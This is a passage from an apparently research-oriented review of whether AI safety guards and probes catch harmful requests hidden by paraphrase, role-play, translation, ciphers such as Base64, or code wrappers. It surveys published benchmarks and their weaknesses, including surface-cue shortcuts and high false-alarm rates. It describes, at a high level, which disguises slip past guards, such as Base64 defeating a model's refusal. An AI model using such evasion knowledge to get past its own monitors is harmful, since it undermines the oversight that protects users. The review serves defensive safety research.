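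Companies now use the general approach. Anthropic lists "a range of rapid response options" among the safeguards it introduced in 2025 for its more capable models, and Huang and colleagues say these include the method from *Rapid Response*. A developer that waits for a real example still leaves its system exposed to the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where one harmful answer could do great damage.

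*DARWIN* relies less on observed attacks by continually training its guard against an attack generator that develops new strategies. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, but this average doesn't separate new variants from attacks that resemble the guard's training data.

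## Why some disguises transfer better than others

The same guard can catch most attacks in one new disguise and almost none in another. Much of the difference probably comes down to whether it can recover the request, meaning work out what the message asks for. A guard can't apply what it knows about harm to a question it hasn't understood. For the lemon cake, the work looks like this:

| Disguise | What the guard must do to find the cake |
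|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Match new words to a familiar meaning |
| Role-play | Pick the request out of the story around it |
| Translation | Understand the language |
| Cipher | Identify the code, undo it and read the result |

The order is only rough, because a large model trained on plenty of Base64 may handle it better than it handles a language with few written texts.

A simple model shows what follows. Suppose a guard recovers the request in a share *r* of the messages in some disguise. It then flags harmful requests at a rate *h* and harmless ones at a rate *f*, as it would in plain text. It flags the messages it can't read at a rate *u*, whatever they hide. Then

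recall = *r*·*h* + (1 − *r*)·*u*

false positive rate = *r*·*f* + (1 − *r*)·*u*

recall − false positive rate = *r*·(*h* − *f*).

Suppose a guard catches 95% of the attacks it can read (*h*), flags 2% of the harmless messages it can read (*f*), and can read a particular cipher a fifth of the time. If it lets through everything it can't read, it catches 19% of attacks and flags 0.4% of harmless messages. If it blocks everything it can't read, it catches 99% of attacks and flags 80.4% of harmless messages. The gap between the two rates is 18.6 percentage points in both cases. Blocking leaves the developer with fewer missed attacks and harmless users with more blocked messages, but it doesn't make the guard any better at telling attacks from harmless messages.

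Akhi's guard is consistent with this model, since it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones far better when they were split, which leaves the words readable, than when they were encoded. But the model assumes that a guard judges a request recovered from a disguise as well as a plain one, which isn't always true.

### Abilities that outran safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalisation" for cases where a chatbot's abilities extend further than its safety training. For example, Claude v1.3 refused to explain which tools would cut down a stop sign, but answered when the same question was encoded in Base64. It had presumably learned Base64 from its huge general training data, while its safety training is unlikely to have contained anything so unnatural.

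Wei and colleagues distinguished this from "competing objectives", where a prompt puts the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to be safe, for example by requiring the reply to open cheerfully. The role-play jailbreaks of the time relied heavily on this conflict. A guard mostly avoids it because it only has to label the text, so a story that gets a chatbot to comply may not get past the guard in front of it.

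Mismatched generalisation is harder for a guard to avoid, because the guard and the protected model are separate and may not be able to decode the same disguises. An enciphered request is useless to an attacker if the protected model can't decode it and easy to stop if the guard can, so the dangerous disguises are those that only the protected model can decode. Guards are usually smaller than the protected model, so there may be many such disguises. Wei and colleagues called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, and warned that larger models could widen the mismatch if safety training didn't expand with them.

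*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats an older test of translated harmful requests on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For frontier models, the gap in unsafe answers between languages with little training text and languages with a lot had largely closed. It was 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Not all guards have made the same progress on translated requests.

### Rewording

Guards often change their verdict when only the wording changes, even though paraphrase should be the easiest disguise to see through. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma on reworded answers, not reworded requests. A small language model, Qwen 1.5, wrote several versions of each answer and discarded those it judged to have changed the meaning. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage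 in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

When a guard labelled an answer unsafe with high confidence, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. High-confidence safe verdicts flipped less than 1% of the time. The figures for unsafe answers are higher than the success rate of any one paraphrase. If each paraphrase had a 10% chance of reversing the verdict, ten of them would have a 65% chance of doing so at least once. But an attacker who can try many paraphrases has the same advantage.

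Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score all versions of an answer alike. If the versions have scores *p*₁ to *pₙ* and the target is *p̂*, training reduces the average distance

(1/*n*) Σ |*pᵢ* − *p̂*|.

When the training target was the mean score, the guards became more consistent partly by shifting towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. A better target favoured the less safe scores, except when a few unusually low scores were pulling the set down. With this target, accuracy rose for five of the six guards.

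The most relevant test used four styles absent from this training: Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. The table shows the share of confident verdicts that at least one rewording reversed, before and after the training.

| Guard | Unsafe verdicts: before | After | Safe verdicts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58% | 37% | 6% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 85% | 27% | 13% | 17% |
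| Granite Guardian, 8B | 20% | 17% | 19% | 27% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 27% | 17% | 49% | 30% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42% | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 55% | 25% | 12% | 10% |

After training on ordinary paraphrases, all six guards reversed unsafe verdicts less often when text was rewritten in strange styles, so training on ordinary rewordings seems to help with strange ones. However, three of the guards reversed safe verdicts more often. Even before the training, strange styles reversed safe verdicts far more often than ordinary paraphrases did, which looks like a mild tendency to treat disguise itself as a sign of unsafe content.

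These percentages are shaky, though. Which answers counted as confidently unsafe depended on the guard's own scores, so the "before" and "after" columns cover different answers. Some groups were probably tiny, since figures such as 18.18%, 27.27% and 54.55% are 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11, rounded.

The rewordings may also have changed the meaning. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs that Qwen 1.5 accepted were close in meaning. Keeping only its most confident judgements raised this to 92% but discarded most of the good paraphrases. In one pair from the study, Llama Guard 3 scored "Don't let anyone in" 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" 0.90, but a careful person might also find the second more reasonable.

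### Requests inside stories and programs

Role-play prompts surround a readable request with other text. Hawkins and colleagues' guard caught nearly all the role-play prompts withheld from its training, but similar prompts remained in the training data.

A computer program can hold a request much as a story can. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested a guard on text they had placed inside short Python programs, for example by splitting it into a list. The guard is a small classifier that reads the activations, or internal activity, of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model. For this test they trained it only on ordinary English, and it scored about 50% on an even mix of harmful and harmless text, no better than guessing. With fewer than five examples of the new format, it came close to 100%.

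Llama 3.3 can read simple Python, and the hidden words were still English, so the failure described at the start shows that a readable request isn't enough. The classifier must also use the request's meaning to reach its verdict when the setting is unfamiliar. Verma and colleagues average the model's activations over every token in the prompt, including the code, which probably dilutes the signal from the request. Long stories may have a similar effect, as they apparently did for GLiGuard.

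The quick recovery is encouraging, but it may be partly due to the choice of test data. The harmful text came from a set of instructions and the harmless text from a set of online comments, so a few examples might have taught the classifier to distinguish instructions from comments rather than harmful text from harmless text.

### Guards in languages they weren't trained on

Translation offers the best evidence on recoverability, because researchers can train a guard in some languages and test it in others. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares guards by F1 score on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic and harmless prompts in many languages.

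| Guard | Languages in guard training | English | Spanish | Arabic | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | English | 93.9 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 17 languages | 91.2 | 89.0 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 94% of the data in 13 languages | 90.2 | 85.3 | 75.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 94% of the data in 13 languages | 92.1 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

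WildGuard was trained to recognise harmful content in English, and much of that ability transferred to Spanish but very little to Arabic. Its definition of harm was the same in all three languages, so the most likely explanation is that its base model handled Arabic poorly.

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained *PolyGuard* mostly on translations of WildGuard's data, along with real conversations in many languages. It did far better than WildGuard in Arabic, which it was trained on, and in the 30 other languages, most of which were not in its training data. Wider training explains only part of this improvement, because PolyGuard also uses a different base model. The 30 languages probably include a few that PolyGuard was trained on, such as German, so its average on unseen languages may be lower.

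A comparison in PolyGuard better isolates the effect of the base model. Kumar and colleagues trained versions with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters on the same data and tested both on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. In English, the large version scored 93.9 and the small one 94.4. In the other nine languages, four of which were missing from the training data, the large version scored 86.4 and the small one 73.6. Both had evidently learned to judge these requests, but the small one recognised fewer of them when they were translated. It scored 84.1 when the requests mixed several languages in one sentence, probably because it could still understand some of the words.

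The size of a language gap can also depend on where the developer sets the boundary between safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which can count as either. The table above counts it as unsafe. When it counts as safe, the 8-billion-parameter version's score drops from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 83.9 to 43.9 in the 30 other languages, so the gap grows from 8 points to 31. The guard apparently still flagged many of the prompts in less familiar languages, but labelled them "controversial" rather than "unsafe" more often than it did in English.

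Comparing scores across languages can mislead because the tests may differ in difficulty. Indonesian and Russian each made up about 5.4% of Qwen3Guard's training data, yet its largest version scored 75.3 in Indonesian and 91.9 in Russian. PolyGuard, which had Russian but no Indonesian in its training data, showed almost the same gap.

A fairer test compares scores on the same language with and without training in it. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) did this for two South Asian languages. In Sindhi, a guard trained only in Hindi had an F1 score of 86.1, while one trained in Sindhi scored 85.6. In Assamese, the Hindi guard scored 83.9 and the Assamese guard 84.7. The transfer gap was less than one point in both languages, at least on this metric.

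Bansal and Mishra built all these guards from XLM-R, a model already trained on text in 100 languages that represents similar languages in similar ways. They sorted the 100 languages into eight clusters by these representations and found that transfer worked best within a cluster. On six languages from the Indian cluster, a guard trained in Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained in Chinese scored 82.7. On six from the East and South-East Asian cluster, the Chinese guard scored 85.8 and the Hindi one 85.1. In both cases, the guard trained on a language from outside the cluster scored less than four points lower.

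Their main guard trained on 13 languages, chosen from all eight clusters. The larger version averaged 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 languages withheld from this training, including Hausa, Georgian and Pashto. That looks like almost perfect transfer, but several of the six test sets contain only harmful requests, so a guard could do well on them by flagging everything. Two of the sets tell different stories:

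| Test set | English | Hausa | Thai | A guard that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam-2K (all harmful) | 82.8 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 100 |
| JBB-Behaviors (half harmful, half harmless) | 78.1 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 66.7 |

The guard did better in Hausa and Thai than in English when every request was harmful, and worse when half were harmless. It may have flagged more requests of both kinds in those two languages, which would explain both results. In Thai, it barely beat a guard that blocks every message. Poor translation could also have made harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart.

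Bansal and Mishra translated both their training data and these tests by machine, and acknowledge that this limits the results. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *BabelSafe* that translated tests often lose local expressions and cultural meanings, and they wrote their own benchmark directly in each language. For example, a translated English request is unlikely to contain the street name that people in Istanbul use for a drug. The larger CREST guard still scored 81.8 on one collection written in Indian languages, against 84.9 on an English translation of the same text, but it scored only 56.8 on another collection, which contained culturally specific material.

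Guards have a similar problem with African languages. Every guard family tested in *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark built around African languages and cultures, scored highest in English, so English results are a poor guide to how well guards protect people who use other languages.

### Three ways to deal with a cipher

A developer can decode the message before judging it, read its meaning from a larger model's activations, or simply block it.

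Decoding is the most direct approach. Software can undo standard encodings such as Base64 and pass the plain text to an ordinary guard. A shifted alphabet has only 25 possible settings, so a program can try them all. Once the text is plain, the guard doesn't need to have been trained on that cipher. This fails when the user invents a code, or describes one earlier in the conversation, because no ready-made decoder exists and the guard must work out the rules itself.

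A small guard might avoid decoding by relying on the work of the protected model. Verma and colleagues looked for a layer of Llama 3.3 that represents a sentence and its translation alike. For *N* English sentences *eᵢ* and their translations *lᵢ*, they scored each layer by

(1/*N*) Σ cos(*eᵢ*, *lᵢ*) − (1/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σ cos(*eᵢ*, *lⱼ*), where *i* ≠ *j* in the second sum.

Here cos measures how similar two internal representations are. The score is high when translations resemble each other more than unrelated sentences do. The score peaked at layer 57 for ordinary languages but was much lower throughout for ciphers, so Llama 3.3 doesn't represent enciphered text the way it represents English.

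Verma and colleagues trained their classifier on layer 57, using 29 languages and 8 ciphers, and withheld 24 languages and 12 ciphers. It averaged 81.9% accuracy on the withheld group, compared with 75.1% for PolyGuard after extra training on the same 37 languages and ciphers. Both averages combine languages and ciphers. Six of the eight training ciphers were shifted alphabets, and so were eight of the 12 withheld ones, so those eight were new variants of a familiar type.

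The only separate results for ciphers combine those used in training with those withheld from it. These results average accuracy over seven test sets, of which five contain only harmful requests and two seem to be about half harmless. The first and last rows of this table are calculated on the assumption that those two sets are half harmless.

| Guard | Widely used languages | Languages with less text | Ciphers |
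|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82% | 76% | 25% |
| PolyGuard (original) | 94% | 79% | 21% |
| Aegis Defensive | 88% | 76% | 83% |
| OMNIGUARD | 88% | 86% | 73% |
| Flags everything | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard let through nearly all the attacks written in cipher. OMNIGUARD did much better, averaging 73% on the ciphers, but a guard that flagged 82% of messages at random would have scored the same. The average therefore can't show that the classifier recovered the hidden requests.

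In the same experiments, the classifier also tended to do better in languages and ciphers where Llama 3.3 could tell positive sentences from negative ones, as expected if recovering the meaning matters. But it sometimes did fairly well where Llama 3.3 was close to chance. Harm may be easier to detect than sentiment, or the classifier may have flagged some ciphers without recovering the meaning of the text.

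A version for images, built on a different model with about 7 billion parameters, behaved more like a guard that needs to read the request. It caught every harmful request shown as rotated or mirrored writing, but only 0.4% of those shown in Base64. Evidently, it did not flag images just because they looked strange.

Aegis Defensive, a guard from the chip company Nvidia, seems to have taken the third route. Its 83% on ciphers is close to the score for flagging everything, and it is unlikely to be much better at reading ciphers than other guards of its size. Nvidia also made a permissive version, and the main difference is that the defensive one treats text labelled "needs caution" as unsafe. The permissive version scored only 5 points lower than the defensive one in widely used languages (83%), but 39 points lower on ciphers (44%). Many of the enciphered messages probably got the "needs caution"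 label.

Blocking all coded text works even on a cipher that nobody has used before, and the guard doesn't need to recognise whether the content is harmful. But it also blocks people with ordinary reasons to send such text, such as programmers who paste Base64 from web pages and configuration files, students who ask about historical ciphers, and puzzle fans who want help with a clue. A guard like Akhi's, which flagged most harmless encoded prompts, would make a coding assistant very frustrating to use. A developer can reduce these false alarms by decoding whatever software can decode, judging the result as plain text, and blocking outright only what remains unreadable.

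### Guards that reason before their verdict

Most guards have to recover a disguised request and judge it in one step. A guard that writes out its reasoning could first decode a message letter by letter, or restate the request hidden in a story, and then judge the result. This should help most with disguises that take several steps to undo, and least with languages the guard doesn't know, since longer reasoning doesn't supply missing vocabulary.

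The best-known guards of this type are designed to generalise to new kinds of harmful request, not to new disguises. *GuardReasoner* (2025) describes a guard trained first on written examples of reasoning and then on hard cases. The training data contained 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). The guard is meant to generalise to open-ended categories of harm. The survey describes another guard, RSafe, as adapting to safety policies that users specify, which also change what counts as harmful.

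X-Guard, which the survey also covers, deals with disguise more directly, but its training data includes 132 languages. Success in those languages would show the value of broad coverage rather than of reasoning about an unfamiliar language.

A comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) provides no evidence that reasoning closes the language gap. A 4-billion-parameter Nemotron guard designed to reason scored 86.6 in English and 81.4 in a group of less common languages. Qwen3Guard, which is the same size but produced no written reasoning, scored 88.9 and 86.7. The two guards also differ in their base models and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

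Sharma and colleagues' trained classifiers caught more attacks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoning step by step, on a test that included withheld transformations. But Claude had no guard training, so the result doesn't show what reasoning would add to a trained guard. To find out, a developer could train the same base model with and without written reasoning, leave every cipher out of both versions' training, and compare them on harmful and harmless enciphered messages.

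## Whether guards rely on surface cues

A guard that can read a disguised request may still classify it by surface cues rather than by what the user is asking for. These cues, which are one kind of shortcut, can include a stock phrase, the structure of a sentence, or the style of the dataset that supplied the guard's harmful examples.

Several researchers have tested directly whether classifiers rely on surface cues, and most found some reliance. But few of the classifiers they tested are known to have been trained on a broad range of synthetic transformations. Many were probes, which can only use what a language model's internal activity already contains, whereas fine-tuning a whole guard can change that activity. The results are therefore good evidence of how a classifier can go wrong, but weaker evidence about guards built the way Anthropic builds them.

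### Near-perfect scores that collapsed

For *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the model's activity at the last token of a prompt to classify the prompt as harmful or harmless. The training data combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts. On new prompts from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate.

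The researchers then tested the probes on three collections that were not in the training data: Dolly, which contains only harmless prompts, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful ones. The harmless training prompts always came from Alpaca. These are the results for two of the models.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
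| Llama 3.1, 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Across all seven models, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the harmless collection and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful ones. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and the larger Llama did worse than the smaller one.

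These scores are close to zero, whereas a probe that guessed at random would have caught about half of the harmful prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's probe grouped nearly all of the harmful prompts with the harmless ones from Alpaca, so they must have resembled Alpaca in some way more than they resembled the harmful training data.

Sentence form is a likely surface cue. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. AdvBench also uses instructions, such as one telling the model to suggest ways of getting firearms illegally. A probe that treated questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would do very well on the familiar data and score close to zero on AdvBench. But this can't be the whole rule, because the same probe classified about 95% of Dolly's prompts as harmless, and Dolly includes many ordinary questions. The probe may have learned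 something narrower, such as the way people ask how to do things they shouldn't.

Part of the collapse may come from the threshold. A probe could score every harmful prompt in a new collection above the harmless ones and still miss them all, if every score fell below a threshold fitted to the old data. Wang and colleagues report accuracy only at a single threshold, so their results can't show whether the probe ranked the prompts badly or the threshold was badly placed.

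They also trained a much simpler classifier, naive Bayes, which only counts how often words and short phrases appear in harmful and harmless prompts. It scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, and usually above 95%. A classifier could therefore pass the test on familiar data without understanding any of the prompts, so a score of 98% is little evidence of what a probe has learned. This doesn't prove that the probes were counting words too.

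### From "make a bomb" to "make a bread"

To test whether the probes were responding to the form of a prompt, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while preserving their grammar and length. For example, "make a bomb" became "make a bread". A probe on the smaller Gemma 3 model correctly labelled 24.4% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless and flagged the rest. Across three models and four prompt collections, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts.

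GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts, changing the sentence patterns but not the harmless content. Most of the false alarms disappeared.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Cleaned: flagged | Cleaned and reworded: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
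| Qwen2.5, 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that the probes relied on form, but the size of the effect probably exaggerates the problem. The cleaned prompts seem to come from each whole collection, including the four fifths that the probes had trained on. If so, a probe trained on a prompt about a bomb, labelled harmful, was then tested on nearly the same words with the opposite label. GPT-4o was also instructed to choose replacements that look or sound like the original, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". This produced strange sentences that few people would type, and some may still contain other suspicious words.

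Wang and colleagues also didn't report whether the probes still flagged *harmful* prompts after the same rewording. If the probes had stopped flagging them, that would have meant they relied almost entirely on form, whereas continued flagging would have meant they had also learned something about harm. The rewording may also have made the prompts more like the harmless training data, since a language model wrote the Alpaca instructions.

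The probes responded to alarming words as well as form. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use such words in innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process. Choosing a different layer or kind of probe didn't solve the problem.

But the language models themselves could recognise the harm when asked directly. Three of them were asked whether each prompt was harmful, and they were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. On HarmBench, the smaller Gemma 3 model was right 98.5% of the time, while the better of the two probes that read its activity caught 29.5%. The probes could fit their training data without using the model's ability to recognise harm. The researchers didn't ask the models about the cleaned prompts, so the models might have misclassified some of those too.

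The probes were trained on a narrow set of plain prompts, in which the harmful and harmless examples came from different sources and often took different forms. Disguising harmful and harmless prompts in the same ways would remove much of that difference, so the experiment can't show how well a guard trained on prompts disguised this way would perform.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested whether more varied training data helps, using 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password, along with harmless material such as office emails. After merging two very similar datasets, Fomin trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

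The main measure is AUC (also called AUROC), which compares the scores of attacks and harmless prompts in pairs, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Ordinary testing here means that the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

| Model | AUC, ordinary testing | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
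| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the probe scored a harmless prompt above an attack in 4 of every 1,000 pairs in ordinary testing, and in 88 of every 1,000 when the dataset was new to it. Across the four models, AUC fell by about 8 to 17 points. Some of this drop may be an artefact of the method. Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so Fomin had to pool the scores of 17 probes to calculate an AUC. The pooled figure falls if some probes give higher scores overall than others.

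Detection rates on individual datasets varied widely around the averages. With Llama and a standard threshold, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training, although both mostly consist of direct requests for harmful material. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

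One reason for the high scores in ordinary testing is that the dataset a prompt comes from often reveals its label. Another classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets have only one label, and two others are more than 90% malicious. Based on the sizes of the datasets, a rule that used only a prompt's source could label about 90% of all the prompts correctly. This is only part of the explanation, because on five datasets with a real mixture of labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

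Fomin also left out whole types of attack, which is closer to withholding a family. When both collections of plainly harmful requests were left out, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and for injections planted in outside material, leaving out the whole type lowered accuracy by only about one point more than leaving out a single dataset. Training on other jailbreak datasets therefore gave almost no improvement on a new one. A tester who withholds a family by withholding one dataset could attribute a drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar attack when it comes mostly from the unfamiliar source.

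### Which features depended on one dataset

Fomin examined the probes with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as the layout of an email. A probe that takes these features as input gives each one a weight, and a large positive weight means the feature counts strongly towards "malicious".

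A feature that picks up a real sign of attack should keep its weight whichever dataset is missing. If *w* is the weight with all the datasets in training, and *w*₋ᵢ is the weight without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

*r* = minᵢ (*w*₋ᵢ / *w*).

Suppose a hypothetical feature has a weight of 2.00 in the full probe. Without the harmless Dolly prompts its weight is 1.96, and without the emails it is 1.80, so the ratios are 0.98 and 0.90. Without a collection of prompt injections called Jayavibhav, the weight drops to 0.06, a ratio of 0.03. *r* is the lowest ratio across all the datasets, so here *r* = 0.03. Fomin found a real feature that kept only 3% of its weight without Jayavibhav. It was much more active on attacks than on harmless prompts, so checking only when it was active would have made it look trustworthy.

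Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off, since 0.3 would give 14% and 0.7 would give 56%.

A feature can have low retention without being spurious. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama depended on Mosscap, a dataset in which every prompt tries to extract a password from a model with the same system prompt. A feature that recognises that system prompt is of little use for detecting attacks elsewhere. But one that recognises attempts to steal a password would also lose most of its weight without Mosscap, because the probe has hardly any other dataset in the benchmark from which to learn that such attempts are attacks.

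### Removing the shortcuts hardly helped

If these shortcuts caused the gap, deleting them should narrow it. Fomin deleted the 14 features on Llama, and the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, in the wrong direction. Other features carried much of the same information, so the deletion had little effect on the probe. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight in training, balancing the types of attack, and training the probe on a version of the activity that hides which dataset a prompt came from. Deleting the 22 shortcuts on Gemma gave the best result, an improvement of 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions in Llama's activity that best revealed the dataset gave the worst, a loss of 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions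 that revealed the dataset must also have contained information the probe needed.

That makes sense if the signs of a dataset and the signs of harm overlap. AdvBench is recognisable partly because its prompts are about crimes, so a method that hides everything recognisable about it will also hide some signs of harm. The results on individual datasets are consistent with this: removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of attacks planted in emails and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent.

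Fomin's results suggest that, at least in a probe, reliance on surface cues is hard to separate from recognition of harm, so a developer may not be able to remove one without affecting the other. Collecting more datasets isn't enough by itself if each new source has its own style and mostly one label. None of the seven remedies applied the same disguises to both harmful and harmless requests, so doing so might still work better.

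### Ten released guards on new prompts

Fine-tuned guards have also done badly on unfamiliar prompts, although the evidence is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young tested ten released guards on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public collections but 57.2 points lower, at 33.8%, on the 145 new ones, which were mostly written to hide a harmful aim behind a professional or personal story.

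Accuracy is hard to compare across the two sets because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through will score much lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. This happened with Llama Guard 3. The larger version's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but its recall on harmful prompts, calculated from the published totals, was roughly 22% on the public set and 20% on the new one, so novelty had little to do with the drop. Qwen3Guard did get much worse at catching harmful prompts, with recall falling from roughly 91% to 30%.

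Young suggests that the guards may have trained on the public prompts, a problem known as contamination. This is a reasonable suggestion, as the public set includes a well-known benchmark and hundreds of jailbreaks that had circulated since 2022 or 2023. The guards that scored best on this set, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, also had the largest drops. But their scores had the most room to drop, and Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

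The new prompts also tested something different, because a guard could understand some of the "attacks" perfectly and still let them through. One asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. Another asks a shop to accept a late return because the customer's grandmother has died. Young reports that the people labelling the new prompts agreed very closely, but they may have shared a stricter standard than the guards' developers had in mind.

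*BELLS-O* tested Qwen3Guard-8B on plainly harmful prompts, many of them new. The guard caught 94.9% of 1,100 harmful prompts and flagged none of 300 harmless ones, when its middle label, "controversial", counted as harmful. The researchers had written or generated about 680 of the harmful prompts themselves. Even if every miss was among those, the guard caught about 92% of them. It can therefore recognise harmful requests it hasn't memorised, and contamination can't be the main reason for its high scores on plain prompts. Its drop on Young's prompts is probably due more to the professional stories and the debatable labels.

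Young also found that some guards are sensitive to the wording of their own instructions. Across seven sets of instructions, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, while the smaller ShieldGemma's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A developer comparing guards could easily mistake the effect of badly matched instructions for a failure to recognise harm.

### Detectors that flag the attack and miss the request

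The clearest evidence that released products rely on surface cues comes from tools built to spot jailbreaks. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes a 2025 benchmark called BELLS, which included 330 direct harmful prompts and more than 4,000 harmful prompts in jailbreak form. ProtectAI's LLM Guard caught 79.9% of the jailbreaks and 0.2% of the direct prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard caught 54.5% of the jailbreaks and 4.9% of the direct prompts. (The paper's summary table swaps these two columns, as its breakdown by type of harm shows.)

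That is partly by design, since the developers of both tools meant them to catch attacks, not harmful topics. But it means the tools recognise the usual phrasing of a jailbreak, and both did badly when a simple encoding such as Base64 replaced that phrasing.

*BELLS-O*, the 2026 successor, ran a crossed test of released products by putting harmful and harmless requests into the same 13 kinds of disguise. It also tested GPT-5.2 as a guard, using a one-line instruction to classify each prompt. It tested only some of the systems on plain prompts.

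| Guard | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 0.3% | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| LLM Guard | Not tested | Not tested | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| PIGuard | Not tested | Not tested | 53.5% | 52.3% |

On this test, LLM Guard and PIGuard flagged disguised harmless requests about as often as disguised harmful ones, so their verdicts were almost no help in telling which requests were harmful. Lakera Guard did better, but disguising harmless requests more than doubled its false alarms. Judged only by recall, which ignores false alarms, Lakera Guard would look slightly better than GPT-5.2.

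The two weaker detectors didn't flag every disguise, either. PIGuard caught less than 7% of the harmful requests placed in a list of ordinary questions and answers, which is more evidence that it reacts to text that looks strange.

Across all the jailbreak collections in *BELLS-O*, specialised detectors had a median false positive rate of 50.4% on harmless requests in attack form, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models. Newer general-purpose models improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 25.6% of these harmless requests and Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4%, with almost the same recall.

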